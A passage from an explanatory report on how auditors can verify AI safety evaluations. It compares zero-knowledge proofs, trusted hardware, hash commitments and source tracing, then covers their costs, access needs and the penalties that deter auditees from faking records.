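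A **zero-knowledge proof** shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. A developer can use one to prove that a model with a particular fingerprint produced a given score, while keeping the model's weights (its learned numbers) private and without requiring anyone to trust a chip maker.

The difficulty has been the amount of computing needed to produce a proof. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) reports that one proof took 46 minutes for a language model with only 250,000 parameters. At that rate, a test with 500 one-token answers would take about 16 days if the proofs ran one after another. Checking each proof took under three seconds.

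*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports much shorter proof times for a text of 512 tokens: 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. At that rate, 500 texts would take about 18 hours for the 13-billion-parameter model. A complete proof could take longer, because these times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on synthetic inputs. The leading commercial models are also much larger than those tested.

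The order of steps in their method is useful for an audit. The auditor decides what to measure, the developer commits to the model's weights, and the auditor then chooses the test items, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. But the developer does see the items, so the auditor needs new ones each time. The method also scores the probability the model assigns to a given text, such as a refusal, which is a narrower measurement than having a judge read the model's own answers.

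Neither an enclave nor a proof would have changed the result of the invented audit. Either would have correctly certified that the assistant answered 480 of the 500 requests safely, but the calculation would not have included the 590 rejected user requests. Liang and colleagues warn against treating their certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or provenance. South and colleagues call an attestation "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

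### What an auditor can confirm in public

Together, these methods weaken the argument that an auditee must choose between secrecy and a checkable record. An auditor of the 500 requests could publish statements like the following without printing any of them:

- The auditee fixed the list of 2,000 candidates on 3 March, before the test, and the list has not changed since. (A hash commitment supports this.)
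- Of the 500 requests, 140 match a public benchmark word for word, and none is an exact duplicate of another. (A program in an enclave can count these.)
- The model with this fingerprint answered 480 requests safely. (An enclave can attest to the score, including the verdicts if an automatic judge runs inside it.)
- The auditor traced 59 random requests and all ten user requests to their sources, and found every one. (This rests on the auditor's word.)

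South and colleagues propose something similar for private benchmarks, with separate proofs of facts about a dataset, each tied to the dataset's fingerprint. In principle, an enclave could also compare the test items with the developer's training data and release only the number of matches. This would address the part of contamination that outsiders usually cannot check, but the developer would have to load all the training data, and the auditor would need a way to confirm that it had.

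Readers need the statement about sources most, and it is the only one in the list that no computer can establish. An auditor still has to check logs outside the test file. Cryptography can make that check harder to evade, for example by fixing the list of test items before the auditor draws a sample, but it cannot replace the check.

### Costs, access and penalties

| Check | What it can catch | Access it needs | What a penalty has to cover |
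|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing listed items back | False sources and dates | The items and the records they came from | False entries |
| Tracing forwards from the source | Hidden deletions | All the source records, including those the auditee did not use | Unexplained gaps, and lost or withheld logs |
| Hash commitment | Changes made after the commitment | The fingerprint before the test and the file afterwards | Failure to produce a matching file |
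| Trusted hardware | A wrong score, or a swapped model or dataset | The encrypted model, loaded into an enclave | Claims without a valid signed statement |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A wrong score or a swapped model | No weights, but the developer has to compute the proof | Claims without a valid proof |

Tracing forwards is the most intrusive of these, because the auditor may have to read the messages of users whose messages never became part of the test. It also requires the broadest legal right of access, and the EU's right of access for notified bodies may not extend to source logs. An auditor can limit the intrusion by examining records on the auditee's premises and taking away only counts.

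Hash commitments cost almost nothing. Tracing mainly takes staff time, about 20 hours for 59 items at 20 minutes each. Schnabl and colleagues want developers to pay for attested audits, since regulators have few resources and developers can best afford them. South and colleagues consider charging whoever challenges a result, the provider, or the loser of the challenge. Making the loser pay would discourage frivolous challenges, but it could also deter a small customer with a reasonable suspicion. For a routine audit, it makes most sense for the auditee to pay, on terms that give it no say over the sample or the report. Without such terms, a funder can gain too much control, as when OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath gave it ownership of the problems and a veto over disclosing its role.

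Checks deter dishonesty only if the expected penalty, which depends on the chance of being caught, exceeds the gain from cheating. Suppose a false record wins an auditee a contract worth $200,000 in profit. If a regulator traces items in every audit and catches 95% of false records, the fine must be about $211,000 to cancel the expected gain. If it traces items in only one audit in ten, the fine must be about $2.1 million. A single day's fine in New York is far below either figure.

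Regulators also have to penalize missing evidence as seriously as false evidence. If a false entry brings a large fine and a lost log brings none, a dishonest auditee will delete the log. A regulator can discourage this by requiring auditees to keep source records for a fixed period, and by directing auditors to report a source as "unverified" when the records are gone. The auditee would then have to explain the missing records to its customers, even if nobody could prove what it had deleted.
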